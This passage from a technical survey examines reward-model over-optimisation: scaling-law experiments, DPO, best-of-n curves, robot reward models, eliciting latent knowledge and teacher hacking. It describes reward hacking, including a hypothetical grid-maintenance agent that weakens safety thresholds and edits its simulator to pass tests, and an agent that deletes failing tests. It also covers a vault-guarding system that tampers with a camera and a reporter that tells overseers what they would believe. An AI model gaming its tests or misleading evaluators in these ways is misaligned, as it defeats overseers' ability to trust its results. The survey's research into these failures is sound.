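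With $a = 0.5$ and $b$ at one in a million, the divergence is about 9 bits, roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. If $p$ is one in a billion, the bound becomes 9 billion bits. A yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit, so the company would need at least 9 billion verdicts. A toy case in the paper shows why the 9 bits are multiplied by a billion. All outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups, of which only one will turn out to be reachable. Since the designer doesn't know which, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in most groups, so the designer has to identify a safe outcome about a billion times.

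Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, with a proxy that penalises outages and rewards passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent agent could have done. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any limit on the information in the proxy, some proxy within that limit beats an ignorant policy at some mild level of optimisation, so the danger comes from optimising the proxy too strongly.

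They claim that the results apply to any objective that current industrial training methods produce. That seems too strong, because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one. A trained surrogate does generalise, though imperfectly, and if it didn't, it would be useless even for routine bug fixes.

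Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that $p$ could stay as small as before, using a special case where the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. But in general, a broad group is easier to reach than any one of its members. "The grid stayed up and nobody weakened the safety checks" covers a vast number of possible log files, and a capable agent could nearly always produce one of them. With $p$ close to 1, the bound falls from 9 billion bits to 9, which rules out almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether good outcomes form broad groups that the surrogate can recognise, including in situations unlike its training data.

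The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes possible. That assumption is hard to reconcile with *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which observes that people have shaped the world to suit themselves and evolved to suit it. The present state of the world therefore carries information about what people want, and it also helps determine which outcomes an agent can reach.

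The information requirement is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. A surrogate built on a language model starts with a great deal of human writing, so it may be able to supply 9 billion bits, although nobody knows how much of that writing is relevant to the true reward. But the paper's own example is far larger, with millions or billions of outcomes that might each take terabytes to specify, and no training set would cover that.

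The theorem applies to a fixed proxy and an agent that finds the proxy's exact maximum. Marklund and colleagues say that updating the proxy as the agent acts should do better, but they leave open when that would be enough to avoid catastrophe. They also note that most current systems stop training early and run with frozen weights, so they do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed. The theorem does not address whether such systems behave as though they were maximising something.

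## Measured over-optimisation: how the trusted score rises, peaks and falls

In theory, the trusted score can fall while the proxy score rises, but researchers can't work out from theory alone when the fall starts for a real reward model or how steep it is. To measure this, they have to optimise against a surrogate in small steps and get trusted verdicts at every step, which is very slow if each verdict takes an hour. Most have therefore used a quick stand-in for the trusted evaluator, and what they can learn is limited by the quality of the stand-in.

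### A large reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

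The answers came from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The team optimised against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, then scored the results with the gold model, which took no human time. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

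In the notation used earlier, this design measures $T - S$, the surrogate's failure to match its trusted evaluator. It cannot measure $V - T$, because the gold model is also a learned model with errors, and the experiment has nothing better to check it against. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred drafts, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, it picked a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

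The experiment can detect errors like the tornado. The pothole scores higher than the sponge on both models, so it appears on the curves as an improvement, although most people would say the sponge is the answer. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case a proxy would match a gold model better than it matches people. All of their models used the same GPT-3 architecture, which makes correlated errors more likely.

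### The two curves

To compare runs, the team needed a measure of how hard each one had optimised, and they used KL divergence. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all possible drafts by proxy score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ drafts has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

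The formula is exact if drafts never tie and an upper bound if they do. Drafts could tie in the earlier example, which had only long and short changes, so the divergence for two drafts was 0.13 nats rather than the 0.19 the formula gives.

Gao's team wrote their results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is the natural scale because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. Moving a standard normal distribution up by $m$, for instance, costs $m^2/2$ nats. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

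$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the divergence penalty denoted by the same letter earlier. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 drafts, about 6 nats. They then tested it on runs of up to 60,000 drafts, about 10 nats, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction. They could not find a similar formula for the proxy score.

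Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak. With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$ ($d^2 = 6.25$ nats), which takes about 1,400 drafts to reach.

| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in trusted score |
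|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The company that drafts 16 versions of each change would already get 79% of the maximum gain, and any number of drafts from 100 to 60,000 would come within 7% of it. Overshooting the peak with best-of-n does little harm because divergence grows so slowly with the number of drafts. This slow growth also makes the peak hard to find with human judges. To distinguish the average at 1,400 drafts from the average at 60,000, the engineer would have to review roughly 1,000 selected changes at each setting, which is 250 working days.

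For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The formula's slope is infinite at zero, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training, as the paper acknowledges.

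Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. Each training step starts from the policy left by the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of, say, 10 nats therefore allows different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and a company that found a safe limit for best-of-n could not apply it to reinforcement learning. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of divergence, although reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score for the same gold score, and later reaches a higher peak.

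Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart effect described above. Ordinary noise makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, which affects $\alpha$. This noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes answers into regions that the surrogate's training data did not cover. They did not test this interpretation of the curves separately.

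### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically with its size. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold $\alpha$ fixed for all sizes and let only $\beta$ shrink. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the invented example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

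More data helped too, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered its held-out loss, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. In the code-review case, 2,000 comparisons would be nearly three times the 700-comparison budget considered earlier, and would take the engineer 500 working days. The threshold may well be lower today, since it comes from 2022 models and the team noted that some of their other internal findings contradicted part of this result.

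The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation, given that a more capable policy might be expected to find the surrogate's errors sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is weak evidence about modern agents, because the comparison covered only two policy sizes and neither policy was capable enough to try to deceive the surrogate.

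Gao's team ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at any given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, which the team could also have achieved by ending training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

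### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao's team could not find a neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a company has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the gain in trusted score grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Their model, as mentioned earlier, treats trusted scores as independent draws from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy picks among suitable responses without knowing anything about their scores. The full upper bound on the gain $\Delta$ is

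$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\big(K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

and the proof handles the two limits separately.

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality about KL divergence. For a normal distribution, the inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The early part of Gao's curves shows this square-root growth.

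The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give the policy no information about the rest. On average, at most $2pM$ of the covered responses suit the prompt. Even with their exact scores, the policy could do no better than pick the highest-scoring one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$.

The maximum of a large set of normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, so additional comparisons soon stop helping much. With $p = 1$ and a divergence limit large enough not to matter, the bound is 5.16 standard deviations for 300,000 comparisons and 5.29 for 600,000, an increase of 2.6%. Doubling the bound from 5.16 would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ comparisons.

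The paper shows that the bound is roughly achievable by constructing a case where the data compares every pair in a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, so the policy learns their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 responses, and the best of them has an expected score of about 3.2 standard deviations. This is well below the upper bound of 5.16, but the two bounds come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of each other as $M$ and $K$ grow.

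Their experiment resembles Gao's but uses newer and more varied models. The gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, so shared architecture is less of a worry. They used up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. They then repeated this with an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights the existing responses instead of training a policy.

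For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The paper's overall figure of 97–99% applies only to noiseless labels. When the team added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%. A plain $\ln M$ did almost as well throughout, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment therefore establishes that returns diminish sharply, but provides much weaker evidence that the square root belongs in the formula.

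Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence limit should grow with $\ln(pM)$, since a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The advice is sensible, but their proof does not explain why the trusted score would fall, because it uses an ideal surrogate that gives each response its expected trusted score given the data. For that surrogate, the average proxy score and the average trusted score are always equal, so more optimisation cannot lower the average trusted score. It can fall only if the surrogate's estimates are less accurate than its data allow, which the theory does not model.

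The law has other practical limits. Reaching the reported peaks requires stopping at the best number of drafts, which the researchers found using the gold model. They did not test human labels or train a policy. The proof also assumes that whoever chose the pairs to compare knew nothing about the scores. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a company that sees how the surrogate scores the changes its agent is currently producing and then asks its engineer about them. The paper leaves that case to future work.

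### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The method still contains a hidden surrogate, because the formula given earlier for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective can be rearranged to calculate a reward from the policy. This *implicit reward* is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training, multiplied by the coefficient of the KL penalty.

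In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of penalty for diverging from the starting model. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than human-written ones. As the policies diverged further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. Many runs peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data and got worse from there.

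The smallest models were the worst affected. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the models must have been exploiting something besides length.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The rise and fall are therefore better established than either formula. The judge here is also a language model, so the caution about $V - T$ applies again.

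Rafailov's team trace the problem to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose the data contains two comparisons of the same two answers, and each answer wins once. DPO's loss is then at its minimum for any policy that gives the two answers equal probability. One such policy writes each of them half the time, and another almost always writes a third answer that nobody has judged. If a separate reward model scores the third answer too highly, the error matters once the policy produces that answer and is rewarded for it. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so scoring the third answer too highly already means writing it too often.

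### Curves with other shapes

The trusted score often rises and then falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out conditions under which selecting by an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the trusted score. According to Wahi's summary of the analysis, the trusted score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

These shapes follow from the density $n u^{n-1}$ above. Let $f(u)$ be the average trusted score of drafts at rank $u$ on the proxy's scale. With one draft, the company gets the average of $f$ over all ranks. As $n$ grows, the choice moves towards the top rank and the expected trusted score approaches $f(1)$. More drafts always help if $f$ rises throughout, and always hurt if it falls throughout. If the surrogate overrates a common superficial trick but gives its highest scores to excellent work, the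 trusted score dips and then recovers as $n$ grows. A company that tested only small values of $n$ would abandon that surrogate too soon.

For the usual hump, take $f(u) = 2u - 2u^{10}$. Quality improves up to about the 77th percentile of proxy score and then collapses, until the top-ranked drafts are as bad as the bottom ones. The expected trusted score is

$$\frac{2n}{n+1} - \frac{2n}{n+10}$$

This curve starts at 0.82 for a single draft, peaks at 1.04 with three drafts, returns to 0.82 with ten and falls to 0.16 with a hundred. The choice of $n$ matters much more here than on the curve in the table, where a company could be wrong by a factor of 40 with little effect on the score.

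The same paper offers HedgeTune, a tuning method that searches for the setting with the highest trusted score. It works with plain best-of-n or with gentler variants, including a new one, Best-of-Poisson, which comes very close to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when proxy scores are evenly spread. The paper reports that hedging this way clearly outperformed standard best-of-n for little extra computation. Any such method needs trusted scores for at least some of the drafts, because no one can tell from the proxy score that the trusted score has passed its peak.

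Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report a case where the trusted score fell almost immediately. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% (chance level) to 7.2%. On a separate set of 84 questions, it had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

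The model had mostly stopped answering. Before training, 90% of its responses contained a properly formatted yes or no, and afterwards 10.9% did, which accounts for the whole drop. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, more than could fit within the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. So the limit may have cut the answers off, or the model may have learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't tell which. The responses that did contain an answer were right 66% of the time, but there were only about 35 of them.

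This was one training run with a hand-written score, so it is weak evidence about learned surrogates and more useful as a warning about monitoring. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate diagnostic score to detect responses that looked lawyerly without being correct, but it depended mostly on length. Once training pushed nearly every response to the maximum length, the diagnostic gave almost all of them the same value and could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

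### How a small misranking produces the whole curve

The robot experiments by Luo and colleagues show both the rise and the fall. In the drawer task described earlier, training on camera-based scores raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised successes by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

The effect also carried over to a physical robot arm. Policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's own record of success. The trusted evaluator here was the physical state of the drawers, so the measurement did not depend on a learned gold model.

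Success never fell in those runs. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the robot's policy fixed and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed starting points for its movements. Under one of the two training algorithms, the selector settled on the starting points with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success dropped in both runs, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

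A made-up version with three outcomes shows how one surrogate can do both. At the start, the robot does very little in 70% of attempts, succeeds in 17% and opens the wrong drawer in 13%. The surrogate scores these outcomes at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.65, so it rates opening the wrong drawer slightly above success. The table shows the best policy under the KL-penalised objective at two penalty strengths.

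| Price of divergence | Does little | Success | Wrong drawer | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 70% | 17% | 13% | 0.26 |
| 0.14 | 5% | 45% | 49% | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.65 |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures, which both score highly, replace useless attempts. Once no useless attempts remain, the proxy score can rise further only if wrong-drawer failures replace successes. Over the last 0.05 of the rise in proxy score, the success rate falls by 35 percentage points. If the surrogate had scored success at 0.65 and the wrong drawer at 0.60, the success rate would never have fallen.

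### Does accuracy on held-out cases predict the outcome?

The surrogate in this example ranks a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, which looks fairly good. Empirical results differ on whether such figures help predict behaviour under optimisation.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether that loss was achieved with a larger model or with more data. They compared held-out loss with the gold score at 1,000 drafts and found what they called weak evidence for this.

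Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out comparisons had little or no correlation with the model's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss predicted win rate no better.

The two findings are compatible. Gao's proxies ranged from nearly useless to fairly good, so a measure of overall quality can rank them. Rafailov's team compared models of equal size trained on the same data. These models differed mainly in how far they had moved from the starting policy. Held-out accuracy uses a fixed set of answers, so it does not measure how much the policy's own answers have changed.

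In the robot experiments, the more specific test did no better than the general one. Luo's team measured how well the surrogate separated successes from wrong-drawer failures across the drawer settings with the selector. This separation had a correlation of only 0.10 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The average score of a wrong-drawer failure minus the average score of all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the same change. This is because, as the made-up example shows, the wrong drawer's rank relative to success hardly matters while optimisation is mild.

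They turned this into a check to run before training. They ran the untrained policy, labelled what it did, scored every attempt with the surrogate, and looked at whether a known kind of failure outscored the behaviour it would replace. This took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their full training studies, and in seven they had made the prediction in advance.

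The check also led the researchers to a repair: for each attempt, they put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places in the simulator, redrew the images and had Robometer score those instead. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the simulator's own record.

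The company could do the equivalent by listing the ways a change can look good but be bad, such as deleting a failing test, and checking how the surrogate scores the examples the agent already produces. This would take the engineer a few hundred hours, which is feasible. But the check only covers failures that somebody has thought to label and that the untrained agent already commits often enough to measure. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so Luo and colleagues treat their prediction as a first approximation when training changes the whole policy.

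## What a surrogate does outside its training data

When training creates new behaviour, the surrogate has to extrapolate, and the verdicts it learned from restrict the extrapolation less than one might expect.

### Two rules that fit every verdict

Suppose the engineer has scored 500 changes, none of which adds, edits or deletes a test. Each score happened to equal the share of the product's 20 tests that passed after the change. At least two rules reproduce all 500 scores. Rule A is the share of the tests *now in the code* that pass, and rule B is the share of the *original 20* that pass.

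The agent then submits a change that breaks 18 of the tests and deletes those 18. Both remaining tests pass, so rule A gives the change a 1, while rule B gives it 0.1. The engineer would notice the deletions and give it 0.1 at most. The rules agree on changes that delete no tests, so no number of further verdicts on such changes would show which rule matches the engineer's scoring, but one verdict on a change that deletes a failing test would.

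Without that verdict, the training method determines the choice. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two shares and $r = w_a a + w_b b$ the surrogate. Since $a = b$ throughout the training data, any two weights that add up to 1 fit it exactly. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, they grow equally and end at one half each. But if the developer happens to record $a$ on a scale from 0 to 3, its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the score, so rule A supplies nine tenths of the score.

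| Scale of the inputs | Error on the 500 labelled changes | Score for deleting 18 failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original tests runs from 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Both shares run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Share of remaining tests runs from 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.91 |

Changing the units moves the score from 0.19 to 0.91, even though the choice of units isn't a judgement about software. A large network has no single setting this simple, but its architecture, earlier training and starting weights make it more likely to learn some of the rules that fit the data than others.

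Reward models show the same dependence. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two kinds of reward model that were trained on the same preference data and, in one set of tests, started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The explicit kind outputs a score directly, while the implicit kind, as in DPO, derives the score from the probabilities it assigns to an answer. The implicit models were less robust when the wording of the answers shifted, but did as well or better when the subject matter shifted. A company that compared surrogates on only one of these shifts could therefore pick the worse model for the other.

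### Shift from the world and shift from the policy

Some distribution shift is not caused by the surrogate. For example, the company might win a customer who needs everything in a programming language absent from the training data. The surrogate's errors will probably grow, but the customer chose the language for reasons unrelated to whether the surrogate overrates it.

Training the agent on the surrogate's scores causes a different sort of shift, because the agent learns to propose more of whatever the surrogate scores highly. Suppose two unusual kinds of change each make up 1% of proposals, and the engineer would score both the same as an ordinary change. The surrogate overrates one kind by 0.3, underrates the other by 0.3, and gives every ordinary change the same, correct score. If events outside the company make both kinds ten times as common, the surrogate's average error is still zero.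 If the company instead trains the agent to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the overrated kind grows to 17% of proposals and the underrated kind shrinks to 0.04%. The surrogate then overrates the agent's proposals by 0.05 on average.

A policy can also drift between behaviours with equal scores. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, so it may not distinguish a valid proof from an invented one. If the invented proof is easier to produce, training can push the policy towards it.

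As the policy trains, its proposals change, which makes old test sets misleading. A sample of last month's proposals contains equal numbers of unusual proposals that the surrogate overrates and underrates, so its errors cancel out. After further training, the policy produces almost none of the underrated kind, so the errors no longer cancel. Collecting new verdicts on the policy's current proposals would correct the sample, but the policy will shift again once it trains against the corrected surrogate.

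### What a copy of the verdict leaves out

A good engineer who reviews a proposal to replace the whole testing framework notices that the case is unusual and spends more than the usual hour on it. The engineer runs the old and new frameworks side by side and perhaps calls a colleague who has seen such a migration go wrong. The training data records only the change and the final verdict. A surrogate that learns to predict the verdict from the change in one second will also take one second on the unusual case, and will output whatever verdict usually goes with similar features.

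The surrogate can learn some caution from verdicts alone. If the data includes enough strange changes that the engineer rejected, the surrogate may learn to give strange-looking changes low scores. But this would be a fixed reaction to certain features, not an investigation, so the surrogate would also reject the strange changes that an investigation would have cleared.

One alternative is to imitate the procedure as well as the verdict. Arbital's *Imitation and justification* proposes this for a program that learns to play Go from humans. The human player gives a reason for each move, such as which groups of stones are dead, and the program learns to produce both the move and the reason. It learns things from the reasons that would be hard to infer from moves alone. The reasons it produces can also expose a mistake, for example when it plays badly because it has classified a live group as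 dead.

In code review, the engineer's notes could play this part, but a network can reproduce the wording of an investigation without carrying one out. If the notes often include "I ran the old tests and they still pass", a surrogate that cannot run anything can learn to write that sentence, and on familiar changes the sentence will usually be true. To copy the procedure itself, the surrogate would need the engineer's tools and enough time to use them, and it would lose some of the speed that justified building it.

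In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that student networks trained to reproduce a teacher network's predictions often showed a surprisingly large discrepancy from the teacher, even when they had the capacity to match it perfectly. They attributed much of this discrepancy to the difficulty of the optimisation. A closer match also did not always make the student generalise better.

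### An overseer too strong to copy

Capacity becomes the main problem when the overseer can do things that the student cannot. Repeated amplification will eventually cause this, since each round adds to what the overseer can do, while the student's size may stay the same. Paul Christiano, who helped devise amplification, gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

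By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is then $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The divergence in the other direction is no help because it is infinite whatever the robot does. The person wants a slow success, which appears nowhere in the demonstrations.

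A surrogate that outputs only a probability of approval fails more gently. Suppose a very strong overseer rejects one redesign in five for reasons the surrogate cannot compute. The surrogate's best prediction is then 80% for every redesign, which is right on average. This becomes dangerous if the agent later starts to produce more bad redesigns. Even when half are bad, the surrogate will still score them all at 80%, and training on that score won't discourage the bad ones. A surrogate that writes full reviews fails more like the robot, because it can copy the overseer's phrases much more easily than the analysis behind them.

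Christiano's reply is to fall back on maximisation. A rater scores how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and the robot learns to get high scores, so it gets credit for a slow success. He calls this response sensible, and the only one that people really understood when he wrote. But it brings back optimisation against an evaluator, which imitation was supposed to avoid, so he thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

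Another reply is that the overseer can adapt to the student. The person could stack the blocks slowly enough for the robot to copy. More generally, an overseer could raise the difficulty in steps and go back when the student stops learning, as a teacher does with a child. *Imitation and justification* also expresses the hope that people can make themselves easier to imitate, but leaves open when this would be enough. Adapting works for the blocks because stacking them slowly is as good as stacking them quickly. In code review, an engineer who gave only the verdicts a quick reader could reach would be easy to imitate, but the company would lose the deeper review it was paying for.

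### What is true and what the engineer would believe

So far the engineer's verdict has been correct, at least on the cases that matter. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when it is wrong. In its example, a vault protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of the sequences that look good keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage accurately in those cases, the model must somehow represent the tampering, even though people watching the footage can't see it.

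Its developers could therefore train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the model's internal state. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answers, such as clumsy tampering by a weak system, and hope that it stays accurate in harder ones. The report describes two reporters that such training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the model's internal representation of events into human terms, so it reports a hidden theft. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

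Both reporters give the right answer in every simple situation, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

This resembles the problem with rules A and B, but it is much harder to fix. One more verdict from the engineer would separate those two rules, but the cases that would separate the reporters are the ones the engineer gets wrong. In the earlier notation, a perfect human simulator has $T - S = 0$ everywhere and leaves the engineer's error, $V - T$, unchanged. A perfect direct translator has $V - S = 0$, so it disagrees with the engineer whenever the engineer is fooled. An audit that uses the same hour of review would count each of those disagreements as an error by the surrogate. A company that selects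 surrogates by agreement with its engineer would therefore choose the human simulator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the simulator or a different reporter, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their argument uses a simplified model in which the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real systems are messier but doubt that this makes honest reporting easier.

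Several proposals try to make training favour the translator. *elk contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the system predict the footage using only the reporter's answers. A human simulator discards more of what the system represents about the world, so predictions based on its answers should be worse, as long as the training data includes situations that need more than human understanding. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the footage, then answer according to that story. Its answers would vary a lot without being more accurate.

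### Teacher hacking

The human-simulator problem is theoretical, but experimental evidence suggests that imitation alone can move a student away from the truth. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) arranged three language models in a chain. An oracle with 3 billion parameters defined the correct distribution of answers. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both first trained on the oracle's answers to 25,000 prompts from a summarisation dataset. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word on 200,000 prompts, each with one fixed answer from the teacher, over 50 passes through this data.

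On held-out prompts, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, while its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. The researchers call this *teacher hacking*. They distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, where a model also gets worse at its training objective on held-out data. Anyone who checked only the student's agreement with the teacher would have seen steady progress.

The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every batch, or when the student went through the fixed data only one to three times. The researchers then kept the number of examples constant but used half as many prompts with two answers each, or a fifth as many with five answers each. The student stayed about as close to the teacher but ended up further from the oracle. Collecting two or three answers to each of the original prompts brought the student closer to both.

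The teacher was equally flawed in all these runs, so its flaws can't be the full explanation. The problem arose only when the student also reused a limited set of examples many times. This matters for surrogates because slow verdicts are scarce and a company will be tempted to reuse them. A small, fast surrogate trained to copy a larger one is also in the student's position, but the company can easily generate fresh verdicts from the larger model, which is the remedy that worked here.

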